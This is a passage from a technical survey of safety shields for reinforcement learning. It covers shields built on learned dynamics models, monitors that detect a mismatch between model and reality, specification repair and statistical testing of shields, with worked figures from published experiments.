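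These safety figures exclude early training, when the Gaussian processes were not yet calibrated and violations occurred. The method also collects its first dataset by taking random actions, so this step needs a simulator or a setting where failures do no harm.

The shield for the hopping robot was safe but not useful. It replaced the agent's action at every step because the invariant set was so small that none of the agent's actions passed the check. The robot earned exactly the 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots need better backup controllers and larger invariant sets.

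Calculating the ellipsoids directly is much faster than simulating random paths. Showing with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.0001 takes about 46,000 simulated paths. In a timing test with N = 100, the direct calculation took 10.4 seconds and 5,000 simulated paths took 800 seconds. The direct calculation would still be too slow for most robots at N = 100, but its time grows roughly in proportion to N and was 0.7 seconds for N = 5. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the Gaussian processes to become too demanding above about 20 state variables.

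### Learning the backup policy

RECREG, whose rollouts follow the backup policy, does not require a precomputed controller or invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the specification. The safety argument is similar to the one above, but the system must start in a state where the backup policy's risk is at most the limit for the whole run, rather than in an invariant set. A safer backup policy lets the shield allow more actions.

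The theorems apply to finite MDPs and not to Gaussian processes. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they calculate the backup policy's risk:

- With known transition probabilities, the calculation is exact and the guarantee holds from the first episode.
- With estimated probabilities, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
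- Without a model, the program learns the risk directly from experience, and the guarantee holds only in the limit.

All three modes assume that any action whose risk is too high shows this within a known number of steps H.

For the second mode, the required number of visits to each state-action pair is proportional to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε′ is the permitted error in the calculated risk. With 100 states, four actions, H = 30, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 800 billion visits, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open.

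In the experiments, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all finite environments with far less data. The exceptions were mainly larger environments, where estimating risk and exploring are harder.

### Reachability analysis over learned equations

Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, learn the dynamics as ordinary equations. Their method, VELM, uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the recorded transitions. The formulas may contain the four basic operations, sines and cosines. For cart-pole, one of the learned equations is

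new position = position + 0.02 · speed

which is simply motion over a time step of 0.02 seconds. Reachability tools can follow such formulas over a whole task, whereas their overestimates grow quickly with neural networks.

The formula alone is deterministic and slightly wrong, so VELM adds an error band on each side, as wide as the largest error in the data. It then builds a shield as follows:

1. Train a neural policy in the learned model.
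2. Approximate it with a much simpler controller, which uses a separate linear rule for each time step.
3. Adjust this controller until a reachability tool proves it safe for the whole task, from every starting state and for every error within the band.
4. Allow an action of the neural policy if every next state in the band lies in the region that the tool has proved safe. Otherwise, use the linear controller.

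The theorem assumes that in every state and for every action, the probability that the real next state falls outside the band is below δ_M. The agent is then still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^t. For 200 steps, this bound is 82% if δ_M is 0.001 and 98% if it is 0.0001. The guarantee holds for any action the neural policy proposes, so it also meets both requirements for a shield, provided that δ_M is correct.

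Wang and Zhu assume that δ_M becomes small with enough data, but they don't calculate it. For 95% safety over 200 steps, δ_M can be at most 0.00026. A designer could test this with about 11,700 new, independent transitions. If all of them fall inside the band, the average probability of leaving it is below 0.00026 with 95% confidence. But this is again an average over the tested states, so the test would miss the ledge. The transitions used to set the band's width can't be reused for this test, because they lie inside the band by construction.

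The experiments covered ten control tasks with five training runs each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier shield that uses a neural model and looks only a few steps ahead. The agents had almost no violations apart from those of the first controller, which explores without a shield because there is no model yet.

The new shield also intervened less often in nine of the ten tasks. In cart-pole, it replaced 12% of the actions, compared with 81% for SPICE. Rewards were similar to those of an unshielded agent except in a model of a molecular network with seven variables. In that task, the system starts close to the unsafe region, and the shield replaced 49% of the actions. On average, building the shields took 28% of the computing time, and learning the equations took 9%.

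These tasks suit the method because short formulas describe them well. *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that its dependence on symbolic regression can limit it in large or highly random environments. A possible sign of this is that learning the equations took 490 seconds in a car-following task where the car ahead accelerates at random, compared with at most 48 seconds in each of the other nine tasks. The random acceleration has fixed limits, so a band can contain it. If a disturbance is usually small but occasionally very large, the band either becomes too wide for any controller to pass the proof or leaves out the large disturbances, which matter most.

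## Detecting during operation that the model no longer fits

The VELM shield's guarantee fails if the real system leaves the error band around the predictions. A running system can detect this by comparing the real next state with the prediction after every action. The comparison can reveal a model mismatch, a difference between the environment model and the real environment that matters for safety. Some mismatches date from the original data, while others appear later, when brakes wear or a floor gets wet.

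### What a single transition can show

If the system makes a transition that the model rules out, the model is wrong. The water-tank model allows an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, so a rise of 3 litres in one second refutes it. Safety-game shields need a check for such transitions, because a shield that follows the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues stops blocking actions after one occurs.

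The check works only if the model rules out some transitions. A Gaussian process gives every next state some probability, so no single observation can contradict it. A faulty sensor can also report an impossible transition. If one reading in 100,000 is badly wrong and the system takes ten readings per second, the check raises a false alarm about every three hours.

Evidence that the model is wrong may also come too late to prevent an accident. The delivery robot's log contained no falls from the bridge, so the first transition that contradicts its model is a fall.

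### Testing for a change in probabilities

Suppose a model gives a robot a 2% chance of slipping at a corner, but someone has since polished the floor and the true chance is now 8%. The model allows both slipping and not slipping, so it takes many visits to detect the change. The system is meant to check after every visit, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe tests that allow constant checking. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each visit. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that the bettor can't expect to gain if the model is right. A bettor who suspects a slip rate of 8% can multiply the wealth by these factors:

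slip: 0.08 / 0.02 = 4

no slip: 0.92 / 0.98 ≈ 0.939

If the true rate is 2%, the expected factor is 0.02 · 4 + 0.98 · 0.939 = 1, so the bet is fair. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the bets are fair, the probability that the wealth ever reaches this level is at most α, even in an endless run.

If the true rate is 8%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

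0.08 · ln 4 + 0.92 · ln 0.939 ≈ 0.053

per visit. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 57 visits. More exactly, the alarm sounds after three slips in the first 21 visits, four in the first 44 or five in the first 67. Over 57 visits the robot slips four or five times on average, where the model predicted about one slip. If a slip means a fall down the stairs, the test finds the problem after several falls.

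That estimate assumes favourable conditions. The table applies the same formula to harder cases.

| Situation | Approximate visits from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The bettor guesses the new rate correctly, α = 0.05 | 57 |
| The same with α = 0.01 | 87 |
| The bettor splits the starting wealth among guesses of 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% | 83 |
| 500 state-action pairs have separate tests that share α = 0.05 | 175 |
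| The model gives an interval of 1% to 5% instead of 2% | 371 |
| The change comes after 1,000 visits at the old rate | 705 |

With an interval, the bet has to be fair for every probability in it, so the bettor can only bet on the difference between 5% and 8%. If the interval includes 8%, the test has nothing to detect, and a robust shield's guarantee still holds. Kurečka and colleagues recommend monitoring intervals because a point estimate from finite data is almost certainly a little wrong, and an alarm about that error adds no information.

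The last row shows a serious weakness. The bettor loses about 3% of the wealth per visit while the model is right, so almost nothing is left when the change comes. One remedy is to divide the starting wealth into 100 parts and begin betting with a new part every 100 visits. The alarm then comes roughly 140 to 180 visits after any change within the first 10,000 visits, and the false-alarm limit stays the same.

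### Pooling evidence from different states

A test that treats each state separately needs many visits to the same state. If one cause affects many states, pooling the evidence from those states reveals a mismatch much faster. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent goes the other way. In reality, wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right in every cell. The agent tries to go left 90% of the time.

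| Information used for the bets | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, as an ideal reference | 130 |
| The model's prediction and the cells' coordinates | 350 |
| Only the probability that the model gave each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every transition | 2,100 |

A check that uses only the predicted probabilities can also miss the wind entirely. If the agent tries left and right equally often, the errors cancel, so outcomes predicted at 25% still occur 25% of the time overall.

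Kurečka and colleagues tested such monitors on 925 combinations of environment, error and model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. False alarms stayed below the 5% limit in every case where the model was right. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which the ideal reference raised an alarm, compared with 21.5% for separate estimates. On grid worlds, the version with coordinates detected the error in 5.6 times as many runs as separate estimates.

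*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) computes a running interval for the model's average prediction quality instead of raising an alarm. The designer can give more weight to safety-critical transitions, such as those leaving a region that is safe forever according to the model. But an average over the whole run reacts slowly, because 100 bad predictions after 10,000 accurate ones barely change it. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that one can infer little about future predictions from past ones alone.

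### Widening the safety margin with conformal prediction

A shield can also react to growing prediction errors without deciding whether the model is wrong. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to robots whose mass, friction or other physical properties change from episode to episode with no signal to the robot.

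Their dynamics model is a weighted sum of neural networks that stay fixed after pretraining. During operation, the program fits only the weights to recent transitions, so the predictions adapt without retraining. If an obstacle is near, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and calculates

safety score = predicted clearance − 2Γ

Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond the required minimum, and Γ is a margin for prediction error. The score subtracts Γ twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score. For example, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.30 metres passes when Γ = 0.10, but if recent errors raise Γ to 0.16, its score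 drops to −0.02 and it fails.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, the method also used to widen the paths of the parking vehicles. If Γ is the 99th smallest of the last 100 prediction errors, the next error is at most Γ with probability at least 99/101, or about 98%. This guarantee requires the 100 past errors and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 values is equally likely. It holds even if the model is inaccurate, but Γ is then large.

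The 98% is an average over all situations. If 2% of the steps take place on ice, the prediction could be wrong on every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. A change in the dynamics also violates exchangeability, because the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with such changes by adjusting the error rate used to set the margin. A miss is a step where the real error exceeds the margin. After each step, the program updates the rate as follows:

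new rate = old rate + γ · (target − 1 if there was a miss, or target − 0 if not)

With a target of 0.02 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0049 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.0001. Five misses in a row push the rate below zero. The margin then becomes infinite, and the shield blocks every action until about 45 correct predictions have brought the rate back above zero.

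Gibbs and Candès proved that over T steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(r, 1 − r) + γ) / (Tγ)

where r is the starting rate. This holds for any data, however the environment changes. But for r = 0.02 and T = 1,000 the bound is 0.197, so nearly 22% of the predictions could miss. It also limits only the frequency of misses and not the risk at any particular step. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, while *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the adaptation but keeps the same kind of long-run guarantee.

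The theorem of Kwon and colleagues assumes that the prediction error is at most Γ with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each step. The long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. With their δ of 2% and an action that always passes, this allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If no action passes at 10% of the steps, it allows 118.

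Adaptive conformal prediction controls only the long-run frequency of misses, so it does not establish the theorem's assumption. Controlling that frequency would be enough for the slightly looser bound δ + ε̄, since a step can be unsafe only if there is a miss or no action passes the shield's check. But the experiments consist of separate episodes, and the shield omits the conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each one while it collects errors, which is when it has the least data on the new dynamics.

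The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps near the end of training, averaged over three runs. The unshielded agent received the true physical properties as input, while the shielded agents had to infer them and also trained with an extra safety term.

| Task | No shield | Shield, 10 sampled actions | Shield, 50 sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
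| Point robot, goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Point robot, buttons | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Point robot, circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| Car, buttons | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Car, pushing | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

The improvements are small, and with 10 sampled actions the shielded agents were less safe in half the tasks. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which make the safety scores unreliable. The shielded agents combined high rewards with few violations more consistently than the six other algorithms in further tests, which used physical properties outside the training range and, in most tasks, extra obstacles. This suggests that the method helps robots adapt, but its guarantee is far too weak for systems in which a single violation would be disastrous.

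### Checking assumptions and repairing the specification

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the environment model as a list of logical assumptions that a program can check one by one. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a part of linear temporal logic whose specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Programs can compute shields from such specifications much faster than from arbitrary formulas.

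Their first example is a pump in a mine:

- Guarantee 1: if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- Assumption 1: after two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together.

If both occur together, no action can meet both guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined. The program detects the violation, pauses the agent and starts a repair. A learning program first weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed events. A second program then checks whether any controller can still meet all the guarantees. If none can, it produces an example of how the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. Here the learning program drops assumption 2 and changes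 guarantee 1 to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".

Georgescu and colleagues proved that the repaired assumptions fit the observed events and that some controller can meet the repaired guarantees, but these guarantees may be weaker than the original ones. In the mine, the repaired shield lets the water stay high for as long as there is methane. Logic alone can't determine which rule to relax. Georgescu and colleagues relaxed the pumping rule because they considered an explosion worse. Before operation starts, a designer should mark the guarantees that no repair may change.

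The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. In the original model, oxygen falls by one unit per step underwater, but in the test it fell by two once the supply reached 48 of 64 units. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped the obligation to reach divers at some depths. The table shows results after the change, with DQN as the learning algorithm for the mine and PPO for Seaquest. CPO limits violations only on average.

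| Task | Agent | Reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | No shield | −672 | 0% |
| Mine | Original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Mine | Fixed controller with the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Mine | Adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Mine | CPO | −780 | 1% |
| Seaquest | No shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | Original shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | Shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |
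| Seaquest | Adaptive shield | 58.8 | 100% |
| Seaquest | CPO | 20.0 | 100% |

For the mine, success means meeting the repaired guarantees, while for Seaquest it means only that the oxygen never ran out. Both changes were also easy to survive. According to the specification, the submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so by the time its oxygen has dropped to 48 units, it is at most 64 units deep and needs at most 32 units of oxygen to surface. If the faster loss had started at 40 units of oxygen, a submarine that had dived straight to the bottom, at a depth of 92, would have needed 46 units to surface and would have run out even with an instant repair.

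Some assumptions can't be checked during operation. The mine specification also assumes that another methane-free period long enough for pumping will always come. No finite record can refute this, so the program can only warn that no such period has occurred for a long time.

### Keeping several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of possible models, each with a controller that a theorem prover has verified. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every model in the set. After each step, the program removes every model that could not have produced the observed transition.

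For example, a car's brakes might slow it by 2, 4 or 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance v²/(2b) is 100, 50 or 33 metres, so the shield reserves 100 metres at first. If braking for one second slows the car by 4 metres per second, the program removes the other two models, and the shield then reserves only 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The agent can rule out models sooner by preferring safe actions for which they predict different results.

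Fulton and Platzer proved that the system is always safe if the true model is in the set of candidate models and every state has an action that all remaining models allow. They also proved that the set eventually shrinks to the true model if the agent keeps experimenting and, for each wrong model, every state has a safe action that would show that it is wrong. Safety doesn't depend on these extra conditions, but without them the shield may stay too strict.

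In a simulated cruise control with an unknown factor in the acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method by Fulton and colleagues had 204. The true model was in the set, so this test confirms the theorem but doesn't show what happens when the true model is missing from it.

If ice reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop. The first attempt to brake then contradicts all three models, which leaves the set of possible models empty. The published algorithm allows every action when the set is empty, because no remaining model rules any out, so a designer has to treat an empty set as an emergency.

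Removal is also permanent, so the guarantee no longer holds if the brakes weaken from 4 to 2 after the program has removed the model with 2. In a second task, where a car first crosses an intersection and then avoids a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models between the two stages. The adaptive bounds of Feng and colleagues work similarly, but with a continuous range of values instead of a list.

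The method can be extended to probabilistic models by running a betting test against each candidate model and removing that model when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. The true model then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee needs no correction for the number of candidates, because removing a wrong model never makes the shield unsafe.

### What to do after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response where standing still is safe. Waiting for a repair isn't safe when a drone is in flight or a mine is filling with water. The stopping manoeuvre may also depend on the model that has just failed, so the designer needs to verify it under much weaker assumptions than those used for the normal shield.

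Another option is to fall back on a shield that relies on fewer assumptions. If the probability of a slip rises from 2% to 8%, a probabilistic shield becomes wrong, but a safety game is unaffected because it depends only on whether a slip is possible. The safety game may block the corner, which is acceptable for a while if there is a detour.

Widening the intervals leaves the agent more freedom. If the alarm comes after 5 slips in 57 visits, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for those visits has an upper limit of 0.19. With a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield then blocks the corner, as it should at a true risk of 0.08. The interval's usual 95% guarantee doesn't hold, because the alarm determined when the counting stopped.

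Relearning takes longest, and old data can hide the change. If the log has 100 slips in 5,000 earlier visits, adding the 57 new visits gives an estimate of 2.1%, almost the same as the old 2%. The program must discard data from before the change, but the alarm doesn't show exactly when the change happened. Routine re-estimation, as in the loop of Brorholt and colleagues, assumes a fixed environment and keeps all the data. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues also warn that errors can persist through updates.

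Before switching to the new model, the system can run it alongside the old one. Henzinger and colleagues present a monitor for such comparisons, which often identified the better of two models after a few hundred observations. It compares average predictions, so the model it picks may still be worse near a rare danger.

The right response also depends on how often the alarm is false. With α = 0.05 for each robot, a fleet of 1,000 robots with correct models may raise up to 50 false alarms. In the corner example, reducing α by a factor of ten adds only about 44 visits before the alarm. If a false alarm only makes the robot take a detour, a larger α is better, because an earlier alarm gives the robot fewer chances to fall.

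### Where the agent never goes

A monitor receives data only from the states the agent visits and the actions it tries there. If a robot passes a ledge once in 10,000 steps, 57 visits take 570,000 steps, or almost 16 hours at ten steps per second. Blocked actions supply no data, so if the shield blocks access to a slippery corner and the floor there later stops being slippery, nobody will notice unless someone tests it deliberately.

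More frequent checks don't help detect an increase in the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the risk of a crash rises from 0.001% to 0.1% per visit. A bettor who backs the increase loses a little wealth on every visit without a crash, so the alarm can't sound before the first crash.

An earlier warning has to come from harmless events that share a cause with the dangerous one. A car can measure how well its tyres grip each time it brakes gently, before it needs to stop at a cliff. Pooling can apply this evidence to places the car has never visited, just as the test with coordinates detected the wind from any cell. But this works only if the cause is shared, and a patch of ice just before the cliff doesn't affect the measurements anywhere else.

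## Testing a shield before use, and violations that tests have found

Before anyone depends on a shield, a tester can deliberately send the agent toward a hazard, such as ice in front of a cliff, in a simulator or on a closed track, whereas a monitor can report the ice only once the agent happens to reach it.

### Stating the claim

A claim that a shield is safe can be tested only if it specifies the violation, its highest acceptable probability, the length of a run, the starting states, the operating conditions and the policies covered. An example is "On dry floors, starting from any charging station, the robot falls in at most 1% of one-hour runs, whatever the agent has learned."

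The claim being tested also has to match the type of shield. A memoryless shield with a risk threshold of 0.01 guarantees only that every allowed action has some continuation with a risk of at most 0.01. The tester checks this by taking the action and then following the safest known policy. A limit on the risk of a whole run is a stronger claim, and to test it, the tester lets the agent take any allowed action at every step.

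Before the first run, the tester should freeze the policy, the shield and the fallback rule, and write down the number of runs and the pass mark. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the horizon until the shield reaches the desired safety probability. That is a reasonable way to tune a shield, but the final version needs to be tested on episodes that weren't used for tuning.

### An agent that tries to break the shield

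Testing a shield with the trained agent shows what risk to expect in use and how often the shield intervenes. The intervention rate matters because a useless shield can pass a safety test. For example, one shield kept the hopping robot upright by replacing every one of the agent's actions.

However, the trained agent may have no reason to take risks. In the chain example, where action B crashes with probability 0.1, an agent that has learned to play A never crashes. Testing with this agent would not reveal that a shield allows a 34% risk of crashing over four steps.

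The tester should therefore train a second, risk-seeking agent under the same shield, with a reward of 1 for causing a violation and 0 otherwise. This is a harder test than running a random agent, as was done for the hybrid-system shields. In the chain, a random agent crashes in about 19% of runs, while the risk-seeking agent crashes in 34%. As a control, the tester should run the risk-seeking agent without the shield. If it rarely causes a violation without the shield, its failure to cause one with the shield is only weak evidence that the shield works.

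For a finite model and a memoryless shield, a model checker can calculate the worst case directly. Write W_h(s) for the highest risk over h steps that an agent can cause from state s using only allowed actions. It is 1 in a bad state, and W_0(s) is 0 in any other. For the remaining cases:

W_h(s) = max over allowed actions a of [ sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · W_{h−1}(s′) ]

One test repeats the safety calculation with the agent's goal reversed, so that the agent seeks violations instead of avoiding them. When the test uses the learned probabilities, it reveals a shield rule that lets risks add up, but it can't reveal errors in those probabilities. An agent trained in the simulator can exploit both faults.

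### Comparing predicted and observed risk

A total count of violations can hide errors that cancel out. The tester should record the state, the action, the predicted probabilities and the outcome of every decision, then compare predictions with outcomes separately for each kind of situation.

The groups should include features that the safety abstraction leaves out. In the late-braking example, the omitted feature is whether the floor is wet. For 1,000 cases of late braking, 50 of them on wet floors, the model predicts 11 failures, and about 11 occur. For the 50 wet-floor cases, it predicts about half a failure, but ten occur.

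One-step predictions are easy to check this way, but safety values need a separate test because they are calculated for an agent that acts as safely as possible after the action. If the trained agent takes further risks, violations can occur more often than predicted even when the model is right. The tester should therefore start runs in chosen states, take the action and then switch to the safest policy. When hundreds of states are tested, some violation rates will differ from the predictions by chance, so states that look wrong need a second test with new runs.

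### Changing the environment

The out-of-range tests by Kwon and colleagues can serve as a template. They trained policies with values of gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested each policy for 100 episodes with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. They also recommend testing rare events and deliberately unfavourable settings.

If a test changes the probabilities but keeps them within a robust shield's intervals, clear evidence of excessive risk points to a mistake in the implementation or in another assumption. Tests with probabilities outside the intervals show how quickly safety declines and whether the monitor raises an alarm before an accident.

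### Counting enough episodes

The zero-violation bound gives the test with the fewest runs, but even a good shield can fail that test by chance. The table shows how many independent runs are needed to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. The last column gives the chance that a shield with a true risk of 0.1% passes.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good shield passes |
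|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The tester has to choose a row before testing. Switching from the first row to the second after seeing a violation gives a bad shield an extra chance to pass. Each training seed also produces a different policy, so a good average across seeds can hide one dangerous policy.

In a benchmark with known probabilities, sampling may be unnecessary. Brorholt and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that each final policy produces an unsafe episode. Their 0.0% for the crossroads therefore comes from that calculation, not from test runs that happened to contain no violations.

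### Finding the cause of a failure

When a shield fails, collecting more data helps only if the learned model caused the failure. To check this, the designer can replace the learned model with the exact one and leave the horizon, threshold, shield rule and specification unchanged.

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The violations stop with the exact model | The learned model is wrong |
| They continue with the exact model but stop with a longer horizon | The horizon is too short |
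| They follow decisions where no action passed the threshold | The fallback rule is bad, or the agent reached a state with no safe action |
| Every action passed, but the risk of the whole run is too high | The shield does not track accumulated risk |
| Runs that meet the formal specification still cause damage | The specification or its labels are wrong |

The crossroads shield failed because its horizon was short, and the aircraft shield relied on its fallback rule. In the gravity environment, a longer horizon made the final policies safer, but using the exact model did not.

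For grid worlds, the library of Pranger and Könighofer can write out the exact model with one function call. It also computes the risk of every action in every state, which the tester can compare with the learned values. For larger environments, a shield can run the simulator itself, as the comparison shield of He, León and Belardinelli does. A physical robot has no exact model, so the best substitute is a more detailed simulator.

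Goodall and Belardinelli ran two versions of RECREG, the shield that checks whether a backup policy can still keep the agent safe. One used the exact probabilities and the other used estimates from visit counts. The table gives the share of safe episodes and the average return for each version.

| Environment | Required safety | Exact model | Estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%; −21.4 | 98.5%; −22.9 |
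| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%; 1.000 | 99.8%; 0.997 |
| Grid world with bombs | 99% | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.6%; 23.2 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%; 0.995 | 98.4%; 0.063 |

In Pac-Man, the estimated model made the agent less safe and eliminated almost all its reward. The shield must have blocked many useful actions while still letting some dangerous ones through. In media streaming, only the version with the exact model fell below the required level, so the learned model can't be the cause. The shortfall of 0.9 percentage points is no larger than the reported margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

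Testing a shield built from an exact model also checks the test itself. The violation-budget shield has a proven guarantee when the model is exact, but in the grid world with bombs its measured safety was 98.5%, below the required 99%. Either the implementation has a fault or the test was too small to measure a difference of half a percentage point.

### Point estimates against robust shields

The most direct evidence on how learned probabilities affect a shield comes from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. They compared four shields that all limit the risk of a whole run:

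- one with the exact probabilities;
- one with point estimates;
- a robust one with intervals and a known transition graph;
- a robust one with intervals and a known p_min instead of the graph.

The last three used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. PPO agents then trained under each shield in two versions of media streaming, two of a grid world and two of Pac-Man.

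At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields built from point estimates often missed the required safety level, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level in all six environments whenever there were enough samples to build them, but their agents earned less when there were few samples.

The grid world shows how a point estimate can miss a danger. Outside a few special squares, the chosen move succeeds with probability 0.9, and each of the four other actions happens instead with probability 0.025. If one of those four leads onto a bomb, ten samples miss it with probability 0.975^10, or about 78%. The estimated probability of that outcome is then zero, so the shield doesn't guard against it. With 100 samples, the probability of missing it is still 8%. A robust shield that is given the graph of possible transitions keeps the outcome in its model even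 if no sample contains it.

The learned-model and exact-model shields used the same rule and specification, so any real difference between them must come from the learned probabilities. But no such difference in safety can appear in one of the six environments, the first version of media streaming. There, the agent may use a fast transfer mode at most 50 times in 100 steps. This count depends only on the agent's own choices, so even ten samples give the right probabilities for it.

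### What fifteen episodes can show

Each evaluation in the study used 15 episodes. If none of the 15 has a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. Whether that is low enough depends on the requirement, which varied widely between environments.

| Required safety | Environments | Violations in 15 episodes that show a failure | Clean episodes needed to show success |
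|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both versions of media streaming, grid world without bombs as a strict rule, slippery Pac-Man | 12 | 5 |
| 95% | Pac-Man | 3 | 59 |
| 99% | Grid world where the agent must reach a medic soon after a bomb | 2 | 299 |

Fifteen clean episodes are more than enough for the four environments with a 50% requirement, but far too few for the other two. A Pac-Man shield with a true violation rate of 10%, twice the limit, still has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation.

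A low measured safety rate can mislead too. Suppose each episode must be safe with at least 50% probability, and the agent takes exactly the risk it is allowed. In half of all 15-episode tests, fewer than half of the episodes will be safe, even though the shield works correctly.

Three random seeds bring the total to 45 episodes. If none had a violation, the bound would fall to 6.4% for the average of the three policies. The published values also average over evaluations made during training, which adds episodes, but from policies that were still changing. The experiment supports the finding that point estimates can make a shield unsafe. It gives weaker support for the robust shields' 95% and 99% safety levels, which rest mainly on the theorem. Thousands more simulated episodes would have tested those levels much more precisely.

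### Violations in other studies

RECREG failed more often in tests with stricter requirements. In Goodall and Belardinelli's detailed results, the version with estimated probabilities met all four requirements of 95% or 96% but missed four of the five requirements of 99%. The results cover the last 100 training episodes of each of ten runs, or 1,000 episodes per environment.

Three of the four misses were small, with safety between 98.4% and 98.6%, and could be due to chance. The fourth was in a grid world with bombs, where 3.3% of episodes were unsafe, more than three times the limit. In the same grid world, Goodall and Belardinelli tried to speed up learning for the version that learns the risk directly. Reusing each recorded step for every state of the specification automaton helped. So did a penalty that encouraged the agent to return quickly to the automaton's initial state. Another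 way of adjusting the penalty made learning less stable.

Shields with neural world models had far more violations. The table shows violations per 1,000 steps for DreamerV3 without a shield, AMBS (whose rollouts follow the agent's own policy), and the neural version of RECREG.

| Task | No shield | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hazards | 56 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Point robot, hazards and vases | 188 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
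| Car, hazards | 84 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Seaquest, oxygen, enemies and surfacing rules | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Seaquest, surface within 30 steps | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The shields prevented most violations in the robot tasks, but episodes there last 1,000 steps, so shielded episodes still averaged about 4 to 21 violations. Under the first Seaquest specification, the shields reduced violations by only about a fifth. In these tests, checking the backup policy instead of the agent's own policy did not reliably reduce violations, although it generally increased the reward.

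For the robots with changing physical properties, Kwon and colleagues tried checking 50 candidate actions instead of ten. This reduced violations in five of the eight tasks and increased them in the other three.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a different problem in a driving simulator, where the shield required a deterministic model that could not capture everything that happened on the road. The remedy was a cautious model that matched the simulator most of the time. This model was good enough to enforce the safety specification in the experiments, but it would need fine-tuning for every new application. The shield's behaviour is undefined if the real world differs from the model.

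Most of these tests come from researchers who proposed one of the methods being compared. Tests of another group's shield are especially useful because the testers have no stake in its success, though they may spend less effort tuning it than their own method. Two examples are Heck and colleagues' power-management test, in which an existing type of probabilistic shield failed despite an exact model, and Waga and colleagues' test of safe padding. Some groups also report weaknesses of their own shields, as Waga and colleagues did for their grid world.

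### Physical robots and deployed systems

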